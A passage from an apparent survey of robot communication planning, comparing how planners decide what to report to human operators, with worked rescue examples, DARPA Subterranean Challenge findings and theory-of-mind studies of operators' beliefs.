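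These experiments are good evidence that neither measure alone describes human communication. They are weaker evidence about what a robot should do, because they show what people choose to send rather than what an operator would want to receive. An operator may well accept helpful exaggeration from a friend but not from a robot.

### Rewarding the robot when beliefs agree

Robot planners have combined the two measures in other ways. In *A Unified Decision-Theoretic Model for Information Gathering and Communication Planning*, Renoux, Veiga and colleagues (2020) supplement the robot's task reward with a reward for agreement between the robot's belief and the operator's. They call the model com-POMDP-IR, short for a communicating POMDP with information rewards.

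In their example, a robot patrols a corridor with an alarm in the middle that can be green or red, and the operator can't see it. The robot's state contains two entries for the colour: what the alarm shows, and what the operator thinks it shows. At each step the robot chooses a movement, a message or silence, and whether to place a kind of bet on a colour. It wins $r_{\text{sync}}$ if the alarm has that colour and the operator thinks so too, and otherwise loses $r_{\text{notSync}}$. If the robot gives these two conditions probabilities $p$ and $q$, the bet is worth on average

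$$pq\,r_{\text{sync}} - (1-pq)\,r_{\text{notSync}}.$$

The designer chooses a threshold $\beta$ and sets the two amounts so that the bet pays on average only when $pq > \beta^2$. With $\beta = 0.8$, a win of 10 goes with a loss of about 17.8, and $pq$ must exceed 0.64. The robot can raise $p$ by looking at the alarm and $q$ by sending a message, so the bet gives it a reason to do both. The bets also let the designer use standard POMDP software, which expects rewards to depend on states and actions rather than on beliefs. (Renoux and colleagues intend the bet to pay only when $p$ and $q$ are each above $\beta$, but their formula also allows 0.95 and 0.7.)

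This design avoids two weaknesses of the entropy score. The designer can set a larger reward for agreeing that the alarm is red than for agreeing that it is green, so the robot could earn more by reporting "the corridor is blocked" than "the corridor is clear". The robot can also earn the reward again at every step, so it loses reward by delaying a report.

The threshold $\beta$ mattered a great deal. A green alarm turned red with probability 0.8 at each step, and a red one turned green with probability 0.1, so in the long run it was red about 89% of the time. With $\beta = 0.6$, the robot could send "red" once and keep winning without ever looking at the alarm. With $\beta = 0.9$, it could never be sure enough of one of the colours. Thresholds of 0.8 for red and 0.7 for green worked well. When 30% of messages were lost, the robot stopped reporting green.

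Renoux and colleagues also measured whether the reports led to good decisions, using a simulated operator who raised the alarm on hearing "red". With perfect communication, the pair did as well as a single planner controlling both. Rewarding agreement worked because the operator's only decision depended on the only fact the robot had to report. If the robot had to report on both a corridor and a battery, the designer would again have to choose a reward for each, and those rewards would not change when the medics passed the junction. The number of actions in the model also rises exponentially with the number of things the operator wants to know about.

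### Information gain as an estimate of team reward

Calculating exactly how a message will change a team's results usually takes far too long. Williamson, Gerding and Jennings, in *A Principled Information Valuation for Communications During Multi-Agent Coordination*, therefore use information as an estimate. Their agents choose actions by

$$R = \alpha R_p + (1-\alpha) R_c,$$

where $R_p$ is the reward for the task and $R_c$ is the KL divergence between an agent's present belief and its belief when it last sent a message, multiplied by a constant. The more an agent has learned since then, the more it gains by reporting.

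In their worked example, an ambulance crew has found a trapped civilian, and a second crew down the road doesn't know. With $\alpha = 0.7$, sending the news scores 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 301 = 125 and starting to dig scores 91, so the first crew sends the news. Repeating it would have an information value of zero, so the crew then digs. But by the same formula, reporting an empty building would also have an information value of 301, because either finding turns a 50% probability into certainty.

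They tested the method in RoboCupRescue, a simulation of a city after an earthquake. With $\alpha = 0$, the crews talked all the time and rescued few people, and with $\alpha = 1$ they never talked. Over a range of values in between, the crews rescued nearly as many people as crews that could share everything without penalty, but that range has to be found by trial.

Williamson, Gerding and Jennings (2009), in *Reward Shaping for Valuing Communications During Multi-Agent Coordination*, remove $\alpha$. An agent first calculates the expected reward of an action if its teammates coordinate with it, $E_u$, and if they act at random, $E_r$. It then assumes that the chance of coordination falls as the team's beliefs drift apart:

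$$\hat{R} = E_r + \Big(1-\frac{B_d}{B_{\max}}\Big)(E_u - E_r),$$

where $B_d$ is the estimated divergence and $B_{\max}$ its largest possible value. Sending a message resets $B_d$ to zero but takes up a turn. A difference in beliefs now matters only if poor coordination would lower the reward, which brings the method closer to a decision-based measure.

| Method | Civilians rescued | Messages |
|---|---|---|
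| Free sharing of everything | 41% | 300 |
| Divergence method | 32% | 35 |
| Earlier method, with α chosen at random | 25% | 108 |
| Silence | 26% | 0 |

The lead over silence is only slightly larger than its margin of error, and the earlier method would probably have done better with a well-chosen $\alpha$. The results are stronger on a smaller test problem, where the new method earned 84% of what free sharing earned, compared with 53% for an algorithm by Roth, Simmons and Veloso. The new method also usually sent fewer messages.

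Both methods worked in a simulation where nearly everything an agent could learn was useful, such as where the civilians and the other crew were. The divergence $B_d$ adds up differences over the whole belief, so in the invented example, finding the spare battery would add 2.08 to it and finding the blocked corridor 2.30. The robot would treat the two as almost equally worth reporting, even though only the corridor is useful to know about. Information gain is therefore a reasonable estimate of usefulness only if someone has already removed the useless facts from the model.

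### Suggesting an action

If only the decision matters, the robot doesn't have to report a fact. Spaan, Gordon and Vlassis (2006), in *Decentralized Planning under Uncertainty for Teams of Communicating Agents*, give messages no fixed meaning. In their example, two agents must meet at one of two places, and only a visit to a third place reveals which is the right one. One agent can make the visit and send a signal to the other, and their joint plan determines what the signal means. An operator can't learn a private code during a rescue, but the robot could send "go south" instead of "the north corridor is blocked", and the medics would save the same 15 minutes.

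An operator who knows how the robot plans can infer only some of its beliefs from a suggestion. In the invented example, going south is better whenever the chance of a blockage is above 25%. An operator told "Go south" can therefore infer that the robot puts the chance at 25% or more, but not whether it has seen rubble or only heard a noise.

The tests in *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* show when this loss matters. On a problem where two agents must avoid a door with a tiger behind it, exchanging only suggestions scored 58.5, almost as much as the 59.5 for sharing everything. On a version of a two-rover Mars problem, suggestions alone scored 19.8, compared with 23.9 for sharing everything. The rovers closed that gap when each message also identified the part of the sender's plan that produced the suggestion, which narrowed down the beliefs behind it. This is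 roughly like saying "go south, because the north corridor is blocked" instead of just "go south".

The agents in these tests also started with the same beliefs, received every message intact and always followed the final suggestion. An operator may reject a suggestion that comes without a reason.

Facts also stay useful longer than instructions. If a second team is about to enter by the north door, "the corridor is blocked" helps them too, while "go south" was advice for the first team. In the simulations of *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022), speakers tended to give instructions when they were concerned with a single known situation, but when they were concerned with unknown future situations they tended to describe what was valuable and let the listener choose. A robot might likewise give an instruction when the medics are seconds from the junction and explain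 the reason as soon as there is time.

### An experiment to separate the measures

None of these studies compared how well human operators did with reports chosen by each measure. An experiment could do so by recording one robot's search of a simulated building and replaying it to every participant, varying only the reports. One group would get the reports that most reduced their uncertainty, using weights they had chosen beforehand. A second would get those that most improved the rescue according to a model of the medics' routes, and a third would get only suggested actions. Every group would receive the same number of messages, so that the number of interruptions could not explain a difference in results.

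The search would need to include facts that score differently on the measures, such as the corridor and the battery, and a point at which an important fact stops being useful. The experimenters would first record how long the rescue took, then give participants tasks that neither the robot's model nor the participants had anticipated: routing a second team, explaining to an inquiry why they had left a room unsearched, and spotting that the robot's camera had failed halfway through.

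If the decision-based group did better in the rescue and no worse on the later tasks, there would be much less reason to report facts with no known use. If it did better in the rescue but worse on the later tasks, the size of the gap would show how much the robot's list of decisions had left out. The group that received only suggestions would probably find the inquiry hardest, because its members could say what they had done but not why.

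## Whether reporting may take time from the task

The robot may have to stop searching to send a fact, even one that is clearly worth sending. How a planner fits messages into each step of the plan determines whether it can represent the lost search time.

### One step, divided three ways

In the model of Chitnis and colleagues, each step includes both an action and a message (or silence), so the robot can search room 4 while reporting on room 3, and the report takes no time from the search. In CommPlan, the kitchen planner of Unhelkar and colleagues, each step is either an action or a message, so a robot that speaks gives up a chance to act and also incurs a penalty for the message. In COM-MTDP, the team model of Pynadath and Tambe, every agent sends a message and then acts within the same step, so the message doesn't use up the agent's turn, but it does lower the team's reward.

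The table applies these structures to the four-room building, where the robot has five movements and eight possible facts to send.

| Model | Choice at each step | Number of options | What a report uses up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chitnis and colleagues | An action and a message together | 5 × 9 = 45 (silence counts as a message) | Nothing |
| CommPlan | An action or a message | 5 + 8 = 13 | One step, plus the message cost |
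| COM-MTDP | A message, then an action | 9, then 5 | The message cost |

Suppose the search needs ten movements and the robot has three facts to report. It finishes after ten steps in the first model and 13 in the second. In the third it finishes after ten, but each report reduces the team's reward.

A designer can represent a lost step with a fixed penalty per message, set to the value of a step, only if every step is worth the same. If fire will reach the stairs in ten steps, a robot that needs all ten to get out can't lose any, while one that needs only five can lose five without harm.

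Which model fits depends partly on the equipment. A robot that sends short texts while driving fits the first model well, but one that has to stand still in the only spot with a signal does not. In the kitchen, the lost steps hardly mattered, since speaking took about 1.6 seconds out of 88 if each of CommPlan's 5.4 messages per run displaced one 0.3-second step.

Some of CommPlan's messages also restricted what the robot did afterwards. Once it had said "I am going to location 3", the planner rewarded it for going there and penalized it for going elsewhere. A search robot that announced it was heading for room 4 would likewise be less free to follow a sound from room 2. A report of what the robot has seen, such as "room 3 is empty", does not restrict it in this way.

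When a robot must use a turn to send a message, it can become less likely to send unnecessary ones, as happened with Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's household agents. A robot that can report without losing time still needs some other reason to leave out unimportant facts.

### A victim beyond radio range

A robot that is out of radio range loses far more than one step by reporting, because it must drive back first. An underwater vehicle that must surface to use its radio faces the same choice between reporting and continuing its task.

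In an invented example, a robot deep in the damaged building finds a victim it can't free. If it keeps searching, the victim's chance of survival is 0.5, because the medics may still arrive in time. If it drives back to report the location, that chance rises to 0.8, but the trip takes time from the search and lowers the expected number of other rescues by 0.1.

A planner that maximizes the team's reward compares a gain of 0.3 rescues with a loss of 0.1 and sends the robot back. Suppose instead that the robot ranks its task strictly above reporting, and its task reward counts only the people it rescues itself. The trip lowers that reward by 0.1, and no score from the operator can make up for the loss, so the robot stays. It would stay even if the trip lowered the other rescues by only 0.001 and the report made this victim's survival certain.

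COM-MTDP can represent the trip because its message cost depends on the state of the world as well as on the message. A designer can make the cost prohibitive wherever the radio doesn't work. The planner then has to compute whether driving to a place where the radio works is worthwhile.

The robot could also search longer and report several finds in one trip. Suppose that in the next ten minutes it has a 40% chance of finding a second victim, who would also need a trip. Waiting would then save 0.4 trips on average, and at 0.1 rescues per trip that is worth 0.04 rescues. So the robot should wait only if the delay lowers the first victim's chance of survival by less than four percentage points.

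### Counting the medics' rescue

The strict ranking gives such a poor result here because the robot's task reward doesn't count the person the medics would save. If the reward counts every survivor, whoever brings them out, the trip raises it by 0.2. The robot then returns even under a strict ranking, and the task and the report no longer conflict.

But the report now affects the task reward, because the medics act on it. Chitnis and colleagues proved that the robot can plan its actions before its messages on the assumption that the human cannot affect the environment. The first stage of their algorithm ignores messages, so it would count the 0.1 rescues lost by driving back but not the benefit of reporting. It would therefore keep the robot inside, although the new reward favours returning. To choose correctly, the robot would have to plan its movements and messages together, which takes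 far more computation.

A designer could avoid most of that computation by treating a report as a delivery. The robot would earn 0.3 for bringing a victim's location into radio range, just as it might for delivering a medical kit, and the first stage could plan both trips in the same way. However, the designer would have to set the 0.3 in advance by guessing what the medics will do. The value would be too high if the medics couldn't reach the room or had already heard the victim calling.

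Reporting never conflicts with the task in the 2018 tests, where every message gets through and the robot recovers every object itself. The paper's opening scenario also has robots rescuing the victims, and putting the task first makes sense for such robots. A robot that can find people but not free them saves lives mainly through its reports, so a rule that never lets reporting slow the search would defeat much of the robot's purpose.

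### Robots underground

DARPA's Subterranean Challenge tested this trade-off with real robots, because they were often out of contact and teams scored nothing for unreported finds. Once the robots had entered the course, only one person on each team, the human supervisor, could communicate with them (*Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge*, 2022). In *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023), Biggie, Rush and colleagues give the fullest account of how a team balanced exploring and reporting. Their team, MARBLE of the University of Colorado, came third in the September 2021 final, where its two wheeled and two four-legged robots had an hour to find 40 objects.

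A MARBLE robot turned back towards radio range once it had three unreported finds, or after five minutes of exploring if it had at least one. The supervisor could adjust both the number of finds and the time. The software gave a weight to each goal that applied, such as exploring or reporting, and the robot carried out the behaviour with the highest total weight.

This rule is a rough version of the calculation in the rescue example. It limits the delay and combines trips, but it doesn't account for the length of the trip or what the robot has found. With a single backpack to report, a robot would turn back after five minutes whether it was two minutes or ten minutes from a signal. The rule is better suited to a contest in which every object is worth one point than to a rescue, where a survivor is far more urgent than a backpack.

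A find scored the same at any point in the hour, but a robot had reason to return before the end because it might break down first. One of MARBLE's four-legged robots slipped on a rock and fell after about 40 minutes, and a wheeled one had a hardware failure after about 37. Counting each robot's time from when it entered the course, there were two failures in about 176 robot-minutes, or one every 88. At that rate, a robot that carried an unreported find for five more minutes would lose it about one time in 18, and one that carried it for 40 minutes would lose it more than a third of the time. Two failures are too few for a precise estimate, but they show why a robot shouldn't save all its reports for the end.

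### What the robots sent first

Each of MARBLE's robots broadcast its latest position and complete list of finds every second, without waiting for a reply. It also passed on what it had heard from other robots, so a robot that came into range for a moment could deliver everything its team-mates had told it as well as its own finds. Maps and pictures were too large to repeat every second, so the robots sent them separately, with pictures at low priority, and checked that they had arrived.

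But the robots also had to return with their pictures. In the final, MARBLE counted a find as unreported until the base station had received its picture, so a robot had to stay in range until the transfer finished. A robot could have gone back to searching sooner if it had reported the find without the picture, but the supervisor needed some way to check the reports. To score six objects that the robots had recognized with their cameras, the supervisor had to go through 21 reports, of which ten were false and five repeated earlier finds.

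Checking mattered more because DARPA limited the number of attempts. Biggie and colleagues give the limit as 40, while *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), a study that recreated the contest's conditions, gives it as 45. MARBLE scored 18 points in 34 attempts, so it did not reach either limit.

Radio relays let a team make fewer trips back to report. Each wheeled robot could carry six radio beacons and drop them along the way. Biggie and colleagues report that the beacons let the four-legged robots report without going all the way back, which made their exploration much more efficient. In exchange, the wheeled robots carried the extra load and started after the others. They also explored less, though mainly because they couldn't cross ground as rough as the four-legged robots could.

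The beacons and a better signal than the team had expected kept the robots in contact over most of the area they explored. The robots may therefore have seldom needed the return rule, which makes the final weaker evidence about it. Most of the missed points also had causes other than reporting. Of the 22 objects MARBLE failed to score, 15 were in places its robots never reached because of stairs, narrow passages or slippery ground. The winning team scored 23 points, so MARBLE might not have caught up even with a perfect reporting rule.

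### What the supervisor saw

The final is also evidence against sending only facts. When the team noticed that the network had spare capacity, it added a low-quality video feed of one picture a second from the four-legged robots. The feed used about 52 of the 125 megabytes sent during the hour. In these pictures, the supervisor spotted objects that the robots' software had missed, which earned five of the team's 18 points. The team would not have scored those five points if its robots had reported only what they recognized, as in the 2018 model.

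MARBLE's results also give some support to Chitnis and colleagues' decision to leave out video. The software missed six more objects that the robots had passed. The supervisor received information about three but overlooked them because of the workload. The other three were in places with no radio contact, so the supervisor could not correct the software's mistake. A robot out of radio range depends much more on its own ability to recognize what matters.

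The supervisor also had to drive. Apart from launching the robots, the supervisor took control five times, for a total of 18 of the 60 minutes. Two of these interventions, through a narrow cave entrance and a foggy tunnel, opened up areas that yielded eight points. Reading reports therefore competed with driving for the supervisor's time. In earlier rounds, the supervisor of CERBERUS, which won the final, had used different computers for different robots. The team moved everything to a single computer for the final.

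Returning too often also causes problems. *CERBERUS* (2022) describes a run in the earlier rounds in which a software bug kept sending a robot home even when it had orders to explore. From about 38 minutes into the mission, the supervisor had to steer it more and more, and after 54 minutes gave up on letting it explore by itself. The bug wasted search time and took up the attention of the one person who could have been checking reports.

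Recent deployments offer less evidence on when a robot should turn back. The snake robots in Venezuela in 2026 had human drivers, so they never had to leave their work to report, and the robots in *FlyKites* (2025) could avoid some trips by serving as relays. None of these accounts compares different return rules on the same course. A simple test would be to run the same robots with return limits of two, five and ten minutes and record what they found, which finds were lost in breakdowns and when the supervisor learned of each find.

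### Movements that inform

A robot can sometimes avoid the trade-off by choosing a movement that both advances the task and informs its teammate. *Planning with Partner Uncertainty Modeling for Efficient Information Revealing in Teamwork* (Lo, Short and Thomaz, 2020) gives the example of a robot making dessert while a person cooks the main dish. The person will soon need salt but doesn't know where it is. The robot has to fetch sugar from the cabinet where the salt is kept, so it takes out the salt as well and puts it where the person can see it.

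They tested the idea with a robot that guided people along a corridor to a destination only the robot knew. An earlier approach, legible motion, makes a robot's path reveal its destination as early as possible. It chooses the path $\xi$ that maximizes

$$H(\xi)\,f(t) - \lambda\,C(\xi),$$

where $H$ measures how well the path reveals the destination, $f(t)$ gives more credit for revealing it early, and $C$ is the cost of the path. The designer chooses $\lambda$, which sets how much of a detour the robot will accept in order to inform.

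Lo and colleagues' planner predicts what the person will believe and do after each possible movement, then picks the movement that is best for the pair. It has no separate reward for informing. A person who wrongly expects to enter the first door will stop there and delay them both, so it helps if the robot shows that it is going further. Showing this before they get close to that door does not help, because until then the person would walk straight ahead anyway.

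The corridor had two classroom doors on the right, and in the test runs the robot always went to the second. With legible motion, it began to swing away from the wall after about four seconds. With the new planner, it went straight for about six seconds and then made a small, brief swerve near the first door. The new planner's route took about 16 seconds, compared with about 17 for legible motion.

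Sixteen people walked with the robot under both planners, in varied order, and answered 18 questions after each walk. Lo and colleagues dropped three people's answers and one other response because the robot had moved jerkily. The remaining participants rated the new planner significantly higher for clear intentions, predictability and social appropriateness. They also rated it more natural, averaging 3.8 out of 5 against 2.9 for legible motion. Ratings of trust were almost the same (3.9 and 3.8). During the legible walks, people often turned to look at the robot or followed it into the middle of the corridor, which suggests that the early swing confused them.

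The result supports giving information when the person needs it, rather than as soon as possible. But the sample was small, and the main results are ratings. Nobody tested how early people could work out which door the robot was heading for. Every participant had taken a practice walk with the new planner, on which the robot went straight to the first door. That practice may have made the planner's later behaviour seem more natural and predictable than the wide curve of legible motion.

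### Planning movements and messages together

Since a movement can inform, the best message depends on what the robot's route has already revealed. Miura and Zilberstein (2024), in *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication*, therefore plan the two together. Their model, Com-OAMDP, has the robot choose an action and a message at each step, as in the 2018 model. But the message can have a cost, and the observer learns from both choices. The robot maximizes the total over time of

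$$R = \lambda R_d(s,a,m) + (1-\lambda)R_b(b),$$

where $R_d$ is the reward for the task, including the message cost, and $R_b$ is the reward for what the observer believes. Unlike a strict ranking, this lets the robot accept a detour or a delay if it improves the observer's belief enough. The designer sets the exchange rate through $\lambda$.

The observer doesn't know the robot's type $\theta$, such as which goal it is heading for. In the simplest case, the observer's belief changes according to

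$$b'(\theta) \propto \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,P(m\mid\theta)\,b(\theta),$$

where $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that a robot of type $\theta$ would make this movement, and $P(m\mid\theta)$ the probability that it would send this message. The observer assumes that the robot usually, but not always, makes sensible moves towards its goal.

In one example, a robot in a maze is heading for goal C, one of five goals that differ in colour and shape. Its first moves make B and D unlikely but fit A, C and E equally well. It then sends the message "green", which is true of A and C but not E, and later "square", which is true of C but not A. Neither the route nor either message would have identified C on its own.

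In their tests, Miura and Zilberstein had the observer assume that the robot sends a true message 40% of the time, a false one 10% of the time, and nothing otherwise. If the route has ruled out B and D, "green" raises A and C from 33% each to about 44% each and lowers E to 11%. If the robot had sent "green" before moving, A, C and D would each have had about 29%. Miura and Zilberstein give this difference as the reason for waiting. But their formula multiplies the evidence together, so the observer reaches the same belief whether the message comes before or after the movement, and an early "green" would only have kept the observer better informed along the way. Waiting helps if sending the message takes time or other resources and the robot can't be sure how its route will turn out, because it may find that it no longer needs the message.

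The formula also treats a repeated message as new evidence. Each "green" quadruples the odds of a green goal over any other, so if the penalty per message is small, a robot could earn reward by repeating it. A real observer would learn little from the repeats and would probably find them annoying.

Messages can also correct a wrong impression given by the robot's movements. In another of their examples, a robot arm sorts rubbish but sometimes drops an item into the wrong bin. Unless the arm says which bin it is aiming for, an observer can't tell whether it slipped or doesn't know where the item belongs. Similarly, if a search robot leaves room 2 because its battery is low, an operator following its position might conclude that the room was empty.

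Planning actions and messages together takes a lot of computation, but Miura and Zilberstein reduce it without planning one before the other. Their maze robot can pair nine movements with up to five messages, counting silence, for up to 45 combinations. A standard search method tries every combination at least once at each decision it explores. Their version chooses a message and then a movement (or the reverse), so it can soon stop exploring a bad message without testing it with all nine movements. In simulations of 60 mazes and 30 sorting problems, this improved some results, most clearly in the sorting task, and rarely made them worse.

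No people took part in these tests. The model also does not fit an operator outside a building, because it assumes that the observer sees everything the robot does. The corridor patrol model of Renoux and colleagues drops that assumption, but its robot informs the operator only through messages. Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025) have since begun to extend observer-aware planning to partial observation in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning under Partial Observability*.

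### When the person cannot see the robot

A robot's movements can inform people only if they see them. *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, by Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni, describes a planner that uses people's positions and the directions they are facing to make the robot's informative movements where they can see them. The researchers tested it online by showing 300 people videos of robot waiters in a restaurant, filmed from a customer's point of view. An operator outside a collapsed building can't see the robot inside, so a swerve or a gesture can't replace a report.

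An operator without a view still gets some information. MARBLE's supervisor had a map showing the route and current activity, such as exploring or reporting, of each robot in radio contact. A robot that turned back early had probably found something. A supervisor who knew the return rule could also learn from a robot's absence, because a working robot that had found something should soon have come back.

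When a robot fails to return, the operator can't tell whether it has broken down or is still searching with nothing to report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot has been out of contact for 20 minutes. It had a 20% chance of breaking down in that time, and a 50% chance of returning with news if it kept working. Its absence raises the chance of a breakdown to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or about 33%. If the robot had to check in every 20 minutes whether or not it had found anything, the operator could be nearly certain that a missing robot was in trouble, but the extra trips would take time from the search.

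## How well a robot can know what the human believes

A fact is worth sending only if the operator doesn't already know it, so a robot that doesn't report everything has to estimate what the operator believes. From inside a building, the robot can't see what the operator has read, misheard or forgotten.

### How a robot forms its estimate

The simplest way for a robot to estimate what a person believes is to track what they could have seen. In *Proactive Robotic Assistance via Theory of Mind* (the ability to work out what others believe and want), Shvo, Hari and colleagues (2022) gave the humanoid robot Pepper a rule that people believe the result of an action if they are in the room where it happens. A camera and a neural network estimate where each person is and which way they are facing. If someone leaves, Pepper assumes their beliefs about the room don't change. Favier, Shekhar and Alami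 (2022) include rules about what people can observe in the robot's planning, so that it can foresee mistaken beliefs.

Such rules need exceptions because someone who comes back can see some of what has changed. A medic returning to a corridor would notice that the rubble was gone, but not that the robot had shut off the gas.

A robot can also keep a log of what it has said. *Modeling Communication of Collaborative Multi-Agent System under Epistemic Planning* (Alshehri, Miller and Sonenberg, 2021) treats a message as an action. An agent can send a fact, such as that there is a survivor at location 1, only if it believes it, and the teammates who receive the message then believe it too. Agents send only new observations that contradict the team's current beliefs and help somebody's task. In simulated search and rescue, they did better than the baseline teams in every scenario. But their teammates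 were programs that accepted every message, and a human operator might not believe everything the robot reports.

Behaviour gives the robot a way to check its log. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a person holds belief $b$ after taking action $a$ is

$$P(b \mid a) \propto P(a \mid b)\,P(b), \qquad P(a \mid b) \propto e^{\tau Q(b,a)},$$

where $Q(b,a)$ is how good the action would look to someone with that belief, and $\tau$ is how reliably people choose the best-looking action. Buehler and Weisswange (2020), in *Theory of Mind based Communication for Human Agent Cooperation*, use this model.

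Suppose the robot thinks there is an even chance that the operator knows the north corridor is blocked, and then hears on the radio that the medics are heading for it. If an operator who knew would send them that way 5% of the time, and one who didn't would do so 80% of the time, the chance that the operator knows falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.80), or about 6%. In *Accommodating Human Variability in Human-Robot Teams through Theory of Mind*, Hiatt, Harrison and Trafton similarly have a robot explain a person's surprising action by simulating several versions of that person, each with different beliefs.

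Finally, the robot can ask the operator. Questions are more useful for learning what the operator plans to do, which determines whether a mistaken belief matters, than for checking whether the operator knows a fact. Asking "Do you know that the north corridor is blocked?" gives the fact away, so the robot might as well have reported it.

### A bowl that moves while its owner is away

Shvo and colleagues work through a case of false belief. Alice puts a bowl in the first cabinet and leaves the kitchen. Bob moves it to the second cabinet and leaves too. The robot, Pepper, has seen everything, so it believes that the bowl is in the second cabinet and that Alice believes it is in the first.

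The robot, Pepper, knows that the bowl is in the second cabinet, but its human teammate thinks it is in the first. Pepper doesn't need to correct her yet, because she won't need a bowl if she comes back to make coffee. But she takes a can of soup, which would be a wasted step if she wanted coffee. Pepper infers that she is making soup and will look for the bowl in the first cabinet, so it tells her where the bowl is.

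The method behind this is epistemic planning, in which a plan can aim at what people believe as well as at a physical result. Let $V(\pi)$ mean that plan $\pi$ would achieve Alice's goal, $B_R$ that the robot believes something, and $B_RB_H$ that the robot believes that the human believes it. For each plan under consideration, here looking in the first cabinet and looking in the second, Pepper tries to bring about

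$$\big(B_R V(\pi) \wedge B_R B_H V(\pi)\big) \;\text{ or }\; \big(B_R \neg V(\pi) \wedge B_R B_H \neg V(\pi)\big),$$

so that the two agree on whether it will work.

On its own, this condition would let Pepper tell Alice that the bowl isn't in the first cabinet and then hide it somewhere else. The two would agree that both plans fail, and Alice would still have no bowl. Shvo and colleagues therefore also require Pepper and Alice to believe that at least one plan will work. Pepper can meet this requirement by telling Alice where the bowl is or by putting it back where she expects it. *GOMA* (2024) also plans speech and physical actions together.

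The logic treats beliefs as true or false and doesn't record how sure anyone is. A robot that weighs the time a message takes has to estimate that too. Suppose a search robot has moved a medical kit from room 1 to room 2. There is an 80% chance that a medic still thinks the kit is in room 1 and a 50% chance that the medic will need it, and looking in the wrong room would take 5 minutes. The expected loss is 0.8 × 0.5 × 5 = 2 minutes, so a one-minute message is worth sending. If the medic already carries a kit and has only a 10% chance of needing another, the expected loss falls to 0.4 minutes and the robot should not send the message.

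Mistakes matter more when they can't be undone. In another test by Shvo and colleagues, Bob wants to tell one colleague a secret without a second colleague hearing it, but he wrongly believes the second is out of earshot. Correcting his belief after he has spoken wouldn't help.

Buehler and Weisswange show two more reasons to leave a false belief alone. Their simulated person walks through a small maze in which a door may be closed. Each step loses 1 point and each message loses 1.5. If the person is about to see that the door is closed, the robot says nothing. In the other case, the person is wrong about where the goal is and knows nothing about the door, which is closed. If the robot corrected only the belief about the goal, the person would go to check the door and end up worse off. A robot that could send both facts at once would avoid this, but theirs could send only one per step.

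### Experiments with people

No people took part in the maze tests, but *Theory of Mind Based Assistive Communication in Complex Human Robot Cooperation* (Buehler, Adamy and Weisswange, 2021) tried the same approach on 14 people who prepared sushi orders with a robot. They pressed buttons to cut, cook and stack ingredients shown on a large screen. An order took about 15 actions, and there were six recipes with similar-looking fish. Eye-tracking glasses recorded what each person had looked at. Everyone did one trial with help and one without, in random order. The help showed the correct recipe or highlighted a place the person might have overlooked, such as the assembly board.

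With help, people made significantly fewer errors (p = 0.014) and recovered sooner from mistaken beliefs. The researchers attributed 481 of 587 errors to people being unaware of something.

However, one of the researchers chose the messages, because the planner took about 8 seconds to compute each step while people acted every 2 seconds. When Buehler and colleagues later ran the planner on the recordings, it made a similar choice at about the same time for 74% of the researcher's messages. It also sent more messages overall. The experiment is therefore good evidence that well-chosen messages help, but weaker evidence that a program can choose them.

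Buehler and colleagues also used the recordings of unassisted trials to compare rules for when a robot should speak. The full planner, which estimates whether a mistaken belief matters, could have prevented more errors with fewer needless messages than a program that corrected every belief it classified as wrong. This supports the idea that a robot should not correct every mistaken belief. But the comparison assumed that each message would have stopped the series of errors it addressed, and some participants had trouble understanding the messages.

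Shvo and colleagues tested how people judge a robot that reasons about a person's beliefs. One group watched videos of the robot Pepper doing this in three situations, and another group watched versions in which it didn't. The reported statistics imply groups of 39 and 41. In all three situations, participants rated the robot that reasoned about beliefs significantly higher for recognizing, predicting and adapting to people's thoughts, and for being helpful. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who watched that robot would have given the higher helpfulness rating about 78–86% of the time, counting ties as half.

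These differences are large, but they concern how people saw the robot. Pepper could not really handle objects, so the researchers placed a phone charger in its hand, closed a door for it and recorded its voice themselves. The videos therefore don't show how often a robot would get someone's beliefs right.

### Language models and their partners' beliefs

A language model might estimate beliefs without hand-written rules about who can see what. *Satori* (2024) describes an augmented-reality assistant that uses one to model what its user believes, wants and intends. In a study with 16 people, the assistant performed as well as designer-prepared guidance that a person controlled behind the scenes. This is encouraging, but an assistant can give good instructions for a known task without knowing much about the user's beliefs.

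The October 2026 household study had less favourable results, as its models were poor at predicting a partner's next action. Predicting actions isn't quite a test of beliefs either, because a model might correctly identify where its partner thinks the cup is and still fail to predict whether the partner will fetch the cup or the plate first.

The bowl story would make a better test. An experimenter could move an object in a simulated home, sometimes while the partner was watching and sometimes while they were away, and then give the partner a task that did or didn't require the object. At several points the experimenter would ask the model where the partner thinks the object is, and separately record whether the model sends the partner a message. Correct answers would show that the model can track the partner's beliefs, but a model that sends the message every time can't judge whether those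 beliefs matter, and one that never sends it isn't using them to decide when to speak.

### When people don't update as the model predicts

Even a correct estimate of what the operator believes now doesn't tell the robot what the operator will believe after a report. Chitnis and colleagues use Jeffrey's rule, under which the operator simply adopts the robot's probability. A more cautious model gives the report a weight $w$:

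$$p' = (1-w)\,p + w\,r,$$

where $p$ is the operator's probability, $r$ the robot's, and $p'$ the result. Jeffrey's rule corresponds to $w = 1$.

The difference can change a decision. In the earlier corridor example, going south is better if the chance that the north corridor is blocked is above 25%. The operator puts that chance at 10% and the robot reports 60%. Under Jeffrey's rule, the operator adopts the robot's figure and the medics go south. If the operator instead gives the robot's report a weight of only 0.2, the new estimate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2, or 20%, and the medics still go north, although the robot assumes its report has solved the problem.

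People sometimes overrule robots, and with reason. *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality* (Natarajan, Xue and Gombolay) studies a person steering a robot across a simulated frozen lake with holes and slippery squares. The person and the robot both make mistakes about which squares are slippery. The robot can stop a move or replace it with another, and the person can go along with this, resist, or give up points to check with a perfect sensor.

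Thirty people each played ten rounds covering five styles of intervention. Teams scored highest on average when the robot took control and explained why, and lowest when it never intervened. Explanations made no significant difference to the scores, but most participants preferred a robot that gave them.

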